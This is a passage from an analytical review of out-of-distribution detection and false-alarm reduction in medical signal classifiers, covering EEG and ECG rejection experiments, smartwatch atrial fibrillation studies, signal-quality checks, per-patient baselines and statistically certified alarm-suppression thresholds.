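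Survey evidence is also inconclusive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey included only 70 nurses, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Staff would probably treat an OOD flag like a less severe alarm, because it doesn't signal an emergency. If only 9% of flags are right, staff would also have good reason to delay checking them.

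## Does rejecting flagged recordings make the remaining diagnoses more reliable?

Rejecting a flagged recording prevents an error only if the model would have misclassified it. A model can classify unfamiliar recordings correctly and misclassify familiar ones, so even a detector that reliably finds unfamiliar recordings may prevent few errors.

### Flags and errors

In a small experiment, Bomatter and Gouk used EEGs from nine people who imagined moving their left or right hand. They trained a classifier and several detectors on one person and tested them on all nine. Signal in the Noise (SITN), the best detector in their benchmark, clearly separated the training person from the other eight. Compared with its accuracy on the training person, the classifier was much less accurate for six of the others but more accurate for two. Rejecting all eight would have prevented many errors but also discarded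 the two most accurate sets of predictions.

The classifier's confidence was highest for those two people, as it should have been, but it was next highest for someone on whom its accuracy was below chance.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to discard wrong predictions, so researchers should measure how well it does that. They call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope. The scope and the training distribution overlap but are not the same, which gives four cases:

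| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution** | Nothing to fix | Even a perfect OOD detector lets the error through |
| **Out-of-distribution** | A perfect OOD detector discards a correct answer | A perfect OOD detector prevents the error |

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on images whose origin they knew, to see how much the two off-target cases matter. They used 27 sets of OOD images and two networks. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new classes, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered, and it also discarded many correct answers. One network was right about 94% of original images and 80% of moderately brightened ones, so rejecting every brightened image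 would discard about four correct answers for each error prevented.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar mismatch in fetal ultrasound. They trained networks on four tasks, including recognising which part of the fetus an image shows and which scanner produced it. Uncertainty about the scanner was the best sign that image quality had changed, but uncertainty about the body part was better for deciding which answers about the body part to withhold.

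### Errors that nobody can collect in advance

The main objection to judging a monitor by the errors it prevents is that this requires examples of those errors. A hospital can collect misread recordings from its current patients and machines, but not from a fault that hasn't happened yet, so a monitor chosen because it catches known errors may do badly on new ones.

I think this objection is right, but it applies to OOD detectors too. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret and Noël, 2023) tested recent detectors on five kinds of shift. The detectors were good at finding new classes, which they were designed to find, but inconsistent on the other kinds of shift. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that researchers can only measure a detector's accuracy on test sets, which can't guarantee its accuracy on other inputs. OOD detectors still have one practical advantage,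 since designers can train them and set their thresholds using only ordinary recordings.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Several of these researchers also made the original argument. Their OOD monitor checks simple properties of the image, such as brightness. Their error monitor looks for unusual values inside the network.

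On ordinary test images, the network was wrong 20% of the time, and each monitor caught about a fifth of those errors. The error monitor rejected 7% of all images unnecessarily, compared with 15% for the OOD monitor. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the error monitor caught only 6%, probably because the noise had also disturbed the internal values that the error monitor relies on.

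The OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, although the network was still right about 68% of those. With a third monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and angle, the system caught 48% of the errors on ordinary images. But the three together unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images, a loss Dario and colleagues consider too high for a safety-critical system.

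### What rejection did for EEG diagnoses

Bomatter and Gouk tested both kinds of monitor on their classifier of normal and abnormal EEG windows. They set SITN's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. For the confidence monitor, they used separate in-distribution data to convert the classifier's top probability into an estimated chance of being right, then rejected windows below 60%. They tested each rule on the original windows alone, then on an equal mixture of the originals and copies resampled to 200 Hz.

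| What the system rejects | Originals: coverage | Originals: accuracy | Mixture: coverage | Mixture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Windows that SITN flags | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Windows with low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Rejecting recordings flagged by SITN brought accuracy on the mixture back to its level on the originals, while rejecting by confidence barely helped. Confidence helped more on the originals alone. Using both gave the highest accuracy on each test set.

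For a mixture of 1,000 windows, these percentages correspond to 675 right and 325 wrong from the classifier alone. With SITN, 505 windows are rejected, and the classifier labels 399 of the remaining 495 correctly and 96 incorrectly. SITN therefore removes 229 errors and 276 correct answers.

The classifier was right on about 55% of the altered windows. With only two possible answers, a coin toss would be right half the time, so a doctor can't do much with a diagnosis like that. Rejecting these diagnoses therefore loses much less than rejecting answers about brightened photographs, where the network was right 80% of the time. Guérin and colleagues' standard would still count it as a large loss, because more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

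SITN rejected half of the mixture only because half of it was altered. If 1% of a hospital's windows were altered in this way, coverage would be about 97.5%.

The benefit would also shrink. With 1% of windows altered, accuracy calculated from the table would be 80.2% with no rejection, 80.8% with SITN and 83.5% with the confidence rule. SITN is more accurate than the confidence rule only when more than about 10% of windows are altered. The comparison isn't quite fair because the confidence rule withholds 12% of ordinary windows, while SITN withholds 1.5%.

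Averages like these understate the value of an OOD detector when the altered windows all come from one source. A wrong sampling rate would probably affect every recording from a particular machine. Diagnoses from that machine would be 55% accurate, and the confidence rule would let about 90% of them through. SITN would block nearly all of them, and staff would notice the sudden loss of coverage and realize that something was wrong. Once they corrected the sampling rate, the recordings would be usable again.

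Resampling to 200 Hz is also a favourable test, because it ruins the diagnosis and SITN detects it almost perfectly. At the same threshold, SITN would miss most mildly filtered windows. Some changes are easy to detect but do little harm. For example, Bomatter and Gouk found that low-pass filtering had less effect on their dementia classifier. Suppose a filter lowers accuracy from 80.5% to 79%, and half of the windows are filtered. A perfect detector that rejects every filtered window would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point and leave half of the windows without a diagnosis.

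### What rejection did for ECG diagnoses

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar test on ECGs. They withheld one disease group at a time, as before, and also added electrode-motion noise to about 16.5% of the test recordings. A recording counted as invalid if it had the withheld disease, added noise, or both. A Deep SVDD filter selected the recordings to pass to the classifier.

The measure is the share of correct decisions among all recordings, including rejected ones. A decision is correct if the system rejects an invalid recording, or accepts a valid one and gets all four remaining diagnostic labels right. One wrong label makes the whole decision wrong, which is partly why the scores look low.

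The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points, depending on the withheld disease. The table shows each method's best result and the share of recordings it rejected to achieve it. The two methods based on classifier uncertainty are Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble.

| Withheld disease | Filter | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0% (22.0% rejected) | 60.1% (28.5%) | 63.0% (26.5%) |
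| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% (28.0%) | 60.9% (35.0%) | 63.3% (37.0%) |
| ST/T change | 61.6% (29.5%) | 62.8% (42.5%) | 62.4% (41.5%) |
| Heart attack | 62.6% (35.0%) | 62.5% (47.5%) | 61.6% (40.0%) |

Beyond these points, rejecting more recordings lowered the score. A made-up example shows why. Of 100 recordings, 35 are invalid and 65 are valid, and the classifier reads 48 of the valid ones correctly. With no rejection, the score is 48. The filter then rejects the 30 most unusual recordings. Of these, 22 are invalid and 8 are valid, and the classifier would have read 6 of the valid ones correctly. The score rises to 42 + 22 = 64. Of the next 20 most unusual recordings, only 5 are invalid, and the classifier would have read 11 of the 15 valid ones correctly. Rejecting these 20 as well lowers the score to 31 + 27 = 58.

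The accuracy of the remaining diagnoses rises from 48% to 60% after the first round of rejection and to 62% after the second. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the second round helped, even though it rejected 11 correct diagnoses and caught only 5 invalid recordings.

The whole gain of 15.0 to 19.4 points comes from withholding answers on invalid recordings, since rejection can't give more patients a correct diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their measure counts a correct rejection the same as a correct diagnosis, although a patient whose recording is rejected because of an unseen disease still doesn't know what is wrong.

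The scores are also optimistic because the researchers tried many thresholds on the test recordings and reported the best one for each method. A hospital couldn't choose thresholds this way without already knowing the diagnoses. The researchers had also chosen the filters using earlier test results. They recommend repeating the experiment with thresholds fixed in advance, on new patients whose recordings contain natural noise.

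### How leaving out recordings inflates accuracy

Smartwatches that look for atrial fibrillation (AF) already reject some recordings, usually by calling them "inconclusive" or "unclassified". The accuracy reported in studies of these devices depends on what researchers do with the rejected recordings.

*Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* tested the Masimo W1 watch. Of 165 people with AF, the watch detected it in 148, classified one person's rhythm as normal and left 16 unclassified. The reported sensitivity is 148/149 = 99.3%, which leaves out the 16 unclassified people. Including them lowers it to 148/165 = 89.7%. Both figures exclude six participants whose recordings the watch labelled as noise and 14 whose heart rates were outside its working range.

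*Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues, 2022) compared three watches on the same 200 patients, half of them in AF. Excluding unclassified recordings had a larger effect in *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, where the watch left 27.9% of recordings unclassified. The table gives the sensitivity for AF with and without the unclassified recordings.

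| Watch | Unclassified, all patients | Sensitivity without unclassified ECGs | Sensitivity with them as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo W1 | 5% | 99% | 90% |
| Apple (Abu-Alrub and colleagues) | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| Samsung (same study) | 10% | 95% | 88% |
| Withings (same study) | 19% | 98% | 78% |
| Apple (*Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*) | 28% | 94% | 66% |

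In Abu-Alrub and colleagues' study, the Withings watch has the highest sensitivity of the three watches if unclassified ECGs are excluded and the lowest if they count as errors. The order can reverse because a watch that classifies only the easy ECGs will rarely misclassify one. These rankings are based on the patient counts because the article seems to have swapped sensitivity and specificity for the Apple and Withings watches in the analysis that excludes unclassified ECGs.

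Counting every unclassified ECG as an error is too harsh, because an inconclusive result doesn't falsely reassure the wearer, who can record again. In the Apple Watch study with 27.9% unclassified, one repeat recording reduced that share and raised sensitivity, but a third attempt lowered accuracy and produced false positives. A fair report would therefore give the share of recordings classified, and the sensitivity both with unclassified recordings counted as errors and with them excluded.

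An inconclusive result doesn't necessarily mean the recording was bad. In Abu-Alrub and colleagues' study, heart specialists could not interpret 15% of the Samsung tracings but only 2% of the Withings ones, even though the Withings software left the most unclassified. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* reports that software from four manufacturers classified 16% of 824 tracings as inconclusive, while a different algorithm classified only 1.2% of them that way. Much of what a device rejects therefore depends on its software and how cautiously the designers built it.

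### Whose recordings get rejected

Rejection is a bigger problem when it affects people with a disease more often than others. The Masimo W1 left 9.7% of people with AF unclassified, compared with 0.6% of those with a normal rhythm. Of the 17 unclassified people, 16 had AF. Nearly half of the participants in that study had AF, so an unclassified result would be weaker evidence of AF in the general population. If 1% of wearers had AF and the device rejected recordings at the same rates, about 14% of unclassified results would come from people with AF. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single unclassified person with a normal rhythm, but it suggests that an unclassified result can be a reason to investigate further.

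Heart rate limits are one cause of inconclusive results. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, found that 15% of results were inconclusive overall. It reports that the Apple Watch gives no rhythm reading above 150 beats per minute, the Samsung watch above 120, and the Withings ScanWatch above 100. Atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast, so these limits exclude some of the people the devices are meant to find.

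*Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* examined 1,093 Apple Watch ECGs from a trial of patients who had undergone a procedure to treat AF. The watch left 31% unclassified. It labelled 119 of them "high heart rate", and experts found AF in 68 of those (57%). Patients were more likely to send in ECGs that the watch had not called normal, so the unclassified share of all their recordings was probably lower than 31%.

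Older people may also get more inconclusive results. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, the odds of an inconclusive result were 4.3 times as high for patients over 65 as for younger ones. If 3% of younger patients had an inconclusive result, about 12% of older ones would, though the wide confidence interval allows anything from about 4% to 32%. The odds were also 3.8 times as high for patients with a previous diagnosis of AF as for those without one. AF is more common in older people, so the two effects may overlap.

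OOD detectors could create similar inequalities without any explicit limit. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that if the training data contain few examples of one class, a detector may flag new members of that class even though they belong in the distribution. In medicine, the smaller class is often the sick patients. A hospital could then see high accuracy on the accepted recordings while the patients who most need a diagnosis don't get one because their recordings were rejected.

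Optical sensors raise the same concern about skin tone. Darker skin absorbs more of the sensor's light, which can weaken the pulse signal, so a quality filter with one threshold for everyone may reject more recordings from people with darker skin. Overall rejection rates can be high. *Wearable Devices for Quantifying Atrial Fibrillation Burden* reviewed six studies, five of them on optical smartwatches, and the share of uninterpretable recordings ranged from 0% to 50.7%. Manufacturers could check for a difference by reporting rejection rates for each skin tone.

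### Testing a detector before and after release

Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend testing a detector on groups of patients that a hospital might encounter, since nobody can test it on every possible input. In their tests on intensive-care records, the best detector recognised COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, while several others only exceeded 0.70. They also suggest checking which measurements produced a high score and asking doctors whether those measurements make sense.

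These tests show whether a detector recognises unfamiliar patients, but not whether the model would have misdiagnosed them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers who want to catch a particular classifier's mistakes should test detectors on those mistakes, including ones with many different causes. Bomatter and Gouk likewise recommend measuring diagnostic accuracy alongside detection whenever possible.

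The right test also depends on what staff will do with a flag. Wong and colleagues suggest judging a detector by how well it recognises unfamiliar data if engineers will use its flags to decide when to retrain the model. They suggest measuring the accuracy of the remaining answers at every level of coverage if the flags will be used to decide which patients to refer to a doctor. Random rejection is a useful baseline for this second test, since it reduces coverage but leaves the expected accuracy unchanged.

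Regulators mostly ask manufacturers to define suitable inputs and keep checking performance, which leaves the choice of detector open. Dario and colleagues explain that, under European aviation guidance, designers should specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work and collect training data that represent them. EU law already requires manufacturers to monitor the performance of medical devices after sale. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also requires instructions that describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration advised makers of AI-enabled devices to report performance for different patient groups and plan how to monitor it after release. Neither EU law limits the share of recordings a device may reject, so a manufacturer can meet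 an accuracy target partly by giving fewer patients a diagnosis.

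## What reduces false alarms, and at what cost?

Researchers disagree about how a model should handle a recording that differs from its training data but that a doctor could still read. Mulder and colleagues think the model should learn to read it. They reserve rejection for unfamiliar classes, where every answer the classifier can give is wrong. A recording with a new artefact or slow drift still has a right answer, so they would remove the artefact or recalibrate the model. Bomatter and Gouk see detection as protection against any shift that can make the model fail.

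Mulder and colleagues accept that some shifts are too large for any model to handle, and Bomatter and Gouk don't argue against better models. The two groups disagree about what to do before a model has learned to handle a shift. EEG windows stored at the wrong sampling rate still contain most of what a diagnosis needs, but Bomatter and Gouk's classifier was right on only about 55% of them. Until someone corrects the rate or retrains the classifier, rejecting these windows is safer. Training the model to handle a change makes more sense when the change is common and predictable, such as muscle noise on a wearable, because a system that rejects the affected recordings will lose many every day.

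### Adapting the model

ADAPTOOD, which Vavaroutas and colleagues designed, adapts an existing ECG model to a new setting. They first trained a convolutional network to recognise atrial fibrillation (AF) in a collection of 8,528 single-lead recordings. When a small labelled dataset arrives from elsewhere, ADAPTOOD works in four steps:

1. It reduces each signal to one number and measures how far the new numbers lie from the old ones, using the Mahalanobis distance and the Hellinger distance (a measure of how little two distributions overlap). It divides each distance by 10 and averages the two to get D.
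2. It uses D to decide how many of the network's L layers to retrain, starting from the output end.
3. It adds small trainable matrices to the network's filters instead of changing all the original weights.
4. It tries ten combinations of optimiser and learning rate and keeps the best.

The formula for the second step is

layers retrained = ½ [L(1 − D) + L exp(−αD)],

where α is a positive constant. With D = 0 the network retrains every layer, and with D = 0.5 and α = 1 it retrains about 55% of them. So ADAPTOOD retrains less of the network as the data become less familiar, although the paper's text describes the opposite. The Hellinger distance also can't exceed 1 under its usual definition, so after division by 10 it barely affects the result.

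The table compares accuracy on five new datasets. The competing methods include ordinary transfer learning, which retrains only the later layers, and two established ways of adapting a model to new data.

| New data and task | Best rival | ADAPTOOD without step 4 | ADAPTOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH ECG, healthy or not | 94.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| PTB ECG, healthy or not | 87.5% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
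| MIMIC ECG, adult or newborn | 88.2% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC optical pulse, adult or newborn | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| CODE-test 12-lead ECG, healthy or not | 89.4% | 90.6% | 92.2% |

ADAPTOOD beat the best rival by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 12.9% in precision is over plain transfer learning on the PTB data, where the best rival was 5 points behind ADAPTOOD. Much of the lead over the best rival came from the search in step 4, and without that search it shrinks to 0.5 to 3.1 points. Vavaroutas and colleagues didn't test a version that retrains a fixed number of layers, so it isn't clear that measuring the shift helps.

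The main drawback is that ADAPTOOD needed labelled examples, 1,000 for the MIT-BIH and PTB data and 100 for the MIMIC data. It therefore can't help with the first recordings from a faulty machine, because a person or a detector has to notice the fault first.

### Checking signal quality first

A separate quality check can remove unreadable windows before the OOD detector scores them, so staff can tell a loose electrode from an unfamiliar heart signal.

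The quality check can prevent most false alarms, but it can also discard most of the recordings. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection from Wrist Photoplethysmography Signals Using Smartwatches* describes a test on 908 half-minute pulse recordings from 12 people with a normal rhythm. Without a quality check, the software wrongly detected AF in 488 of them. A check based only on the watch's motion sensor passed 349 recordings, 110 of them with false detections. The paper's own check passed 134, with three false detections. Discarding the same number at random would have left about 72 false detections, so the check was clearly better than chance at removing them. But it also left the wearers unmonitored for 85% of the time. The same check passed 289 of 292 recordings that people had judged clean, so movement had probably spoiled most of the recordings it discarded.

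The amount of data lost to quality checks depends heavily on the device and the activity. *Clinical performance of an atrial fibrillation burden tracking algorithm* reports that these checks usually excluded 0% to 6% of data, but excluded 8% to 52% of data from electrodes woven into clothing. Losses were highest during vigorous activity such as running.

Rejected recordings can also contain the events that doctors are looking for. In *False Alarm Reduction in BSN-Based Cardiac Monitoring*, a quality check rejected 148 of 15,884 ECG segments. These held 1,273 heartbeats, of which 204 (16%) were abnormal. The reported accuracy figures for part of the same collection imply that about 6% of beats there were abnormal, so the check seems to have rejected abnormal beats at a higher rate than normal ones. Software that has learned the shape of a regular heartbeat may classify a chaotic rhythm as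 noise. *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* cites earlier work on intensive-care alarms, which concluded that quality checks should be specific to each rhythm.

Rejecting poor-quality recordings may also exclude some groups more than others. *Assessing Electrocardiogram and Respiratory Signal Quality of a Wearable Device (SensEcho)* describes a quality check applied to 1,144 patients' recordings from a wearable vest. The group with the worst signals contained a larger share of women, which the researchers suspect was due to the hardware.

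In the San Francisco study, Drew and colleagues rated the signal as good for about three quarters of all the alarms they reviewed. No quality check could have removed most of the false alarms without also rejecting readable signals.

Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, gave measures of signal quality and heart rhythm to the same classifier, so it could still use a doubtful signal instead of discarding it at a hard cut-off. On 500 alarms withheld by the organisers of a public competition, the classifier kept 95% of the genuine alarms and silenced 85% of the false ones. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers changed their method for slow-heart-rate alarms after seeing their first results on the same alarms.

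### Agreement between channels

An electrical artefact on an ECG doesn't make the heart contract, so a monitor can compare the ECG with a second signal, such as blood pressure, and treat an event as suspect if it appears in only one of them.

*Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (Fu, Raffaele and Pillai, 2026) requires a mechanical sign of contraction for every heartbeat on the ECG. The software uses the first 40 seconds of a recording to learn the wearer's usual delay between the electrical signal and the contraction. It then accepts a beat only if the mechanical sensor responds within 40 milliseconds of the expected time. To test the software, Fu, Raffaele and Pillai inserted fake beats into the ECG at random points between real ones.

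Using the ECG alone, the detector accepted every fake beat in resting volunteers. Adding a chest vibration sensor, with a threshold that kept 95% of real beats, reduced this to 5.6%. During exercise, with a heart-sound sensor, the figure was 34.8%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers read the mechanical signal 20 seconds late, so it depended on the timing of the second signal and not merely its presence.

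The best sensor to add isn't always the one that works best alone. Suppose a real beat raises sensor 1 by μ₁ and sensor 2 by μ₂, both measured in standard deviations of the sensor's noise, and the correlation between the two sensors' noise is ρ. In Fu and colleagues' model, sensor 1 alone separates real beats from fake ones with a strength of μ₁², and sensor 2 adds

(μ₂ − ρμ₁)² / (1 − ρ²).

If μ₁ = 2 and μ₂ = 1, sensor 1 has a strength of 4. Sensor 2 adds 1 if the noise is uncorrelated and nothing if the noise correlation ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, it adds 3.4, because the sensors then share almost all their noise and the software can subtract it. In a test with four mechanical sensors, the best single sensor let through 12.3% of the fake beats, the best weighted pair let through 6.2%, and all four together let through 6.7%.

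Losing 5% of real beats is a considerable drawback, since it amounts to about 5,000 beats a day at a heart rate of 70 beats per minute. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers corrupted only the ECG, while real movement disturbs both sensors at once.

A mechanical check can also suppress a real alarm. During ventricular fibrillation, the heart's electrical activity is chaotic and the heart doesn't contract properly, so a rule that ignores electrical activity without a contraction could ignore a cardiac arrest. A blood-pressure check can instead miss an emergency in which the pressure still looks normal. Au-Yeung and colleagues cite an algorithm that silenced alarms if the blood pressure looked normal. It removed 59.7% of false alarms and no genuine ones for most rhythms, but it silenced 9.4% of genuine ventricular tachycardia alarms, possibly because some patients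 keep a fairly normal pulse during that rhythm, at least for a while.

### Waiting for several flags in a row

Requiring several consecutive flags before sounding an alarm is easy to implement. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of ten-second windows, and the alarm now requires three flags in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the 86 false flags a day from the earlier example become one false alarm every 116 days.

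If a loose electrode caused the first flag, though, it will probably cause the next two. Let q be the chance that a false flag follows another false flag. The rate is then 0.01 × q²:

| Chance that the next window is also flagged (q) | Windows that complete a run of three |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.81% |
| 100% (one lasting fault) | 1% |

A designer can measure q on ordinary recordings before relying on the rule. If a fault lasts, the system can at least merge consecutive flags into one alarm.

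Waiting for three consecutive ten-second windows also misses events shorter than 10 seconds, which can overlap at most two windows, and it adds at least 20 seconds of delay. Au-Yeung and colleagues note that the US standard for heart monitors requires an alarm within 10 seconds of the start of ventricular fibrillation, so the rule is too slow for that rhythm, though an OOD flag is rarely so urgent.

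Most of the evidence on delaying alarms comes from low-blood-oxygen alarms, which often resolve on their own. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of monitoring from 3,430 hospital patients to project alarm rates. With the limit at 85% oxygen saturation, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduced projected alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Lowering the limit to 83% while keeping the 20-second delay reduced them to 1.9. In intensive care, *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings* found 62% fewer alarms with an 88% limit and a 25-second delay than with a 90% limit and a 15-second delay.

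These studies replayed stored measurements, so they show how many alarms would disappear but not whether patients would come to harm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that ten more seconds of delay would remove up to 55% of slow-heart-rate alarms, and that also lowering the limit from 40 to 35 beats per minute would remove up to 97%. But anaesthetists in a survey the paper cites considered 48 beats per minute a reasonable limit, on average. A compromise is to set the delay by both the size and the duration of the breach, as does a feature of Philips monitors described in *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*.

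### A baseline for each patient

A detector that compares each new recording with the patient's earlier ones can stop flagging harmless peculiarities. For example, it would treat a lifelong bundle branch block as normal for that patient, who would otherwise get thousands of false flags a day.

Kim (2026), in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, tested this on heartbeats from adhesive chest patches. Kim, who works for the company HUINNO, started with a classifier that compares each beat with a template for each type of beat. The system picks out probably normal beats from the first five minutes of a recording and moves the templates to fit them. It needs no labels from a doctor.

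The difficult part is deciding which templates to move. Supraventricular beats start above the lower chambers and then spread along the normal pathway, so whatever makes a patient's normal beats look unusual also affects the supraventricular ones. Ventricular beats spread by a different route. Kim therefore moved the normal and supraventricular templates but did not move the ventricular one.

On 973 recordings from 493 patients, false ventricular alarms fell from an average of 41.1 an hour to 13.2. That is still more than 300 a day, although half of the recordings had 1.2 an hour or fewer. Kim chose the method and the main comparison before opening this dataset but calculated the hourly alarm rates afterwards. The classifier's overall score for abnormal beats rose in 272 of the 451 patients for whom Kim could compare it, stayed the same in 92 and fell in 87, or about one in five.

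Adjusting the wrong templates can make a classifier miss disease. When Kim adjusted only the normal template, the share of supraventricular beats that the classifier caught fell from 61.0% to 18.4%, because these beats resemble normal ones and the classifier labeled them as normal. Adjusting both templates raised the share to 66.9%.

The more basic danger is that the patient may already be ill when the system learns the baseline. If someone is in AF from the first minute, the system learns their irregular rhythm as normal, and a detector that looks only for change will flag their recovery. *AI on the Pulse* (2025) describes a patient monitored at home whose blood pressure was stable but repeatedly fell outside standard limits. The monitoring model learned to treat it as the patient's "personal normality", which prevents repeated alarms about something the doctors already know. But persistently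 high blood pressure damages the body even if it never changes, so if nobody had diagnosed it, the same adjustment would have removed the only warning.

A baseline that keeps updating can also miss slow deterioration. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure rises by 1 mmHg a day, and the system raises an alarm if a reading is 20 mmHg above the average of the previous 14 days. That average lags about 7.5 days behind, so each reading is only about 7.5 mmHg above it. After two months, the pressure has risen by 60 mmHg without an alarm. Adding a fixed limit avoids this, but brings back some of the alarms that the personal baseline was meant to remove.

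### Training on varied devices and noise

Designers can also reduce false alarms by training on more varied data, so that fewer ordinary recordings are unfamiliar to the model. In Venton and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to the training ECGs recovered most of the accuracy the network had lost.

*SL-S4Wave* (Wu, Deep and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a network without diagnoses. The network learns to give similar features to a raw signal and a filtered copy of it, and different features to signals from other patients. It thereby learns to ignore whatever the filter removes, so the choice of filter is important. If the filter removes slow changes, for example, the network may learn to ignore a shifted ST segment along with the baseline wander.

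Another option is to collect data from many devices. *Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices* (2025) presents a model pretrained on recordings from 1.7 million people. The model reached an AUROC of 0.967 for telling genuine from false ventricular tachycardia alarms, among the best results on that task. However, few hospitals could assemble such a large collection themselves.

Varied training data help a classifier more clearly than they help an OOD detector. If the detector's training data include noisy recordings, it will stop flagging mild noise, but its scores for ordinary recordings will also spread out. This makes a small change caused by an unseen disease even harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

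### Resetting the threshold at each site

A hospital can keep the network and use its own recordings to reset only the threshold. This corrects for local differences in equipment, but repeated resets can hide a deteriorating sensor.

The main difficulty is finding enough patients to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 independent normal windows, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. One patient produces 10,000 ten-second windows in about 28 hours, but those windows are correlated, so the hospital needs recordings from many patients.

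A threshold for silencing alarms is more expensive still, because the hospital has to know which alarms were genuine.

### Silencing alarms with a statistical limit

Syed and Yasaei calculated how many labelled alarms such a threshold needs, using the VTaC collection of ventricular tachycardia alarms. Their network uses the signals before an alarm to estimate the probability p that the alarm is genuine. The system keeps the alarm if p is high, suppresses it if p is low, and defers it to a person if p is in between.

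Some methods limit the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, for example to 5%. To choose a threshold, they test each candidate on a set of labelled alarms, count how many it suppresses and how many of those are genuine, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true share. Of the thresholds whose bound is below 5%, they use the one that suppresses the most false alarms.

Trying many candidates makes it likelier that one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With k candidates, the permitted chance of error for each is 0.05/k. If a threshold suppresses n alarms and none is genuine, the upper bound is

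1 − (0.05/k)^(1/n).

With one candidate, the bound falls below 5% once n reaches 59. The required n rises to 138 with 59 candidates and to 191 with 885. Each suppressed alarm that was genuine raises the required n further.

On the official test set of 482 alarms, the system suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones, with the limit set at 5%. These are averages over three training runs, which suppressed two, three and one of the 137 genuine alarms.

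The limit restricts what percentage of the suppressed alarms can be genuine. The percentage of all genuine alarms that are suppressed can be much higher. In a larger experiment on the whole collection, with the limit raised to 10%, the system suppressed 16% of all genuine alarms, although only 7% of the alarms it suppressed were genuine, which was within the limit.

The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent. VTaC's 5,037 alarms come from only 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one recording come from the same patient and monitor. Syed and Yasaei repeated the calculation by resampling whole recordings, which didn't change any decision, but they describe this as a sensitivity check rather than a second guarantee.

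In a stricter test, the researchers chose the threshold on one set of alarms and checked it on another. With 885 candidates, a threshold passed in one of 15 runs on the whole collection, compared with 11 when the same alarms were used for both steps. A run failed when there were too few labelled alarms to rule out that the system would silence too many genuine ones, in which case it suppresses nothing. When the software chose a shorter list of candidates, eight runs succeeded, but the researchers devised that rule after seeing the poor result.

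Most of the 885 candidates existed because the system had a second score, for signal reliability, and could suppress an alarm only if this score was high enough. Using the score never improved the results. With p alone there were 59 candidates, and thresholds passed the stricter test in six runs instead of one. The score did respond to bad signals, falling by 0.32 on average when baseline wander was added, while p hardly moved. But the researchers had trained it on artificial faults, so it may not detect the real conditions that make p wrong.

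The guarantee is also an average over all patients. In the whole-collection experiment, 6% of alarms had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Of the suppressed alarms in this group, 7.5% were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with all signals present. A hospital could choose not to suppress these alarms, and because there are so few, it would lose little of the reduction in false alarms.

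Syed and Yasaei project that a 5% limit needs between 500 and 4,000 labelled alarms, depending on the network and the number of candidates. A 2% limit needs at least 2,000, and in their larger experiment more than 8,000. Any hospital that wants its own certified threshold would have to pay experts to label that many alarms. Someone must also decide what happens to deferred alarms. Ventricular tachycardia can't wait for a reviewer, so deferred alarms for it would probably still have to sound.

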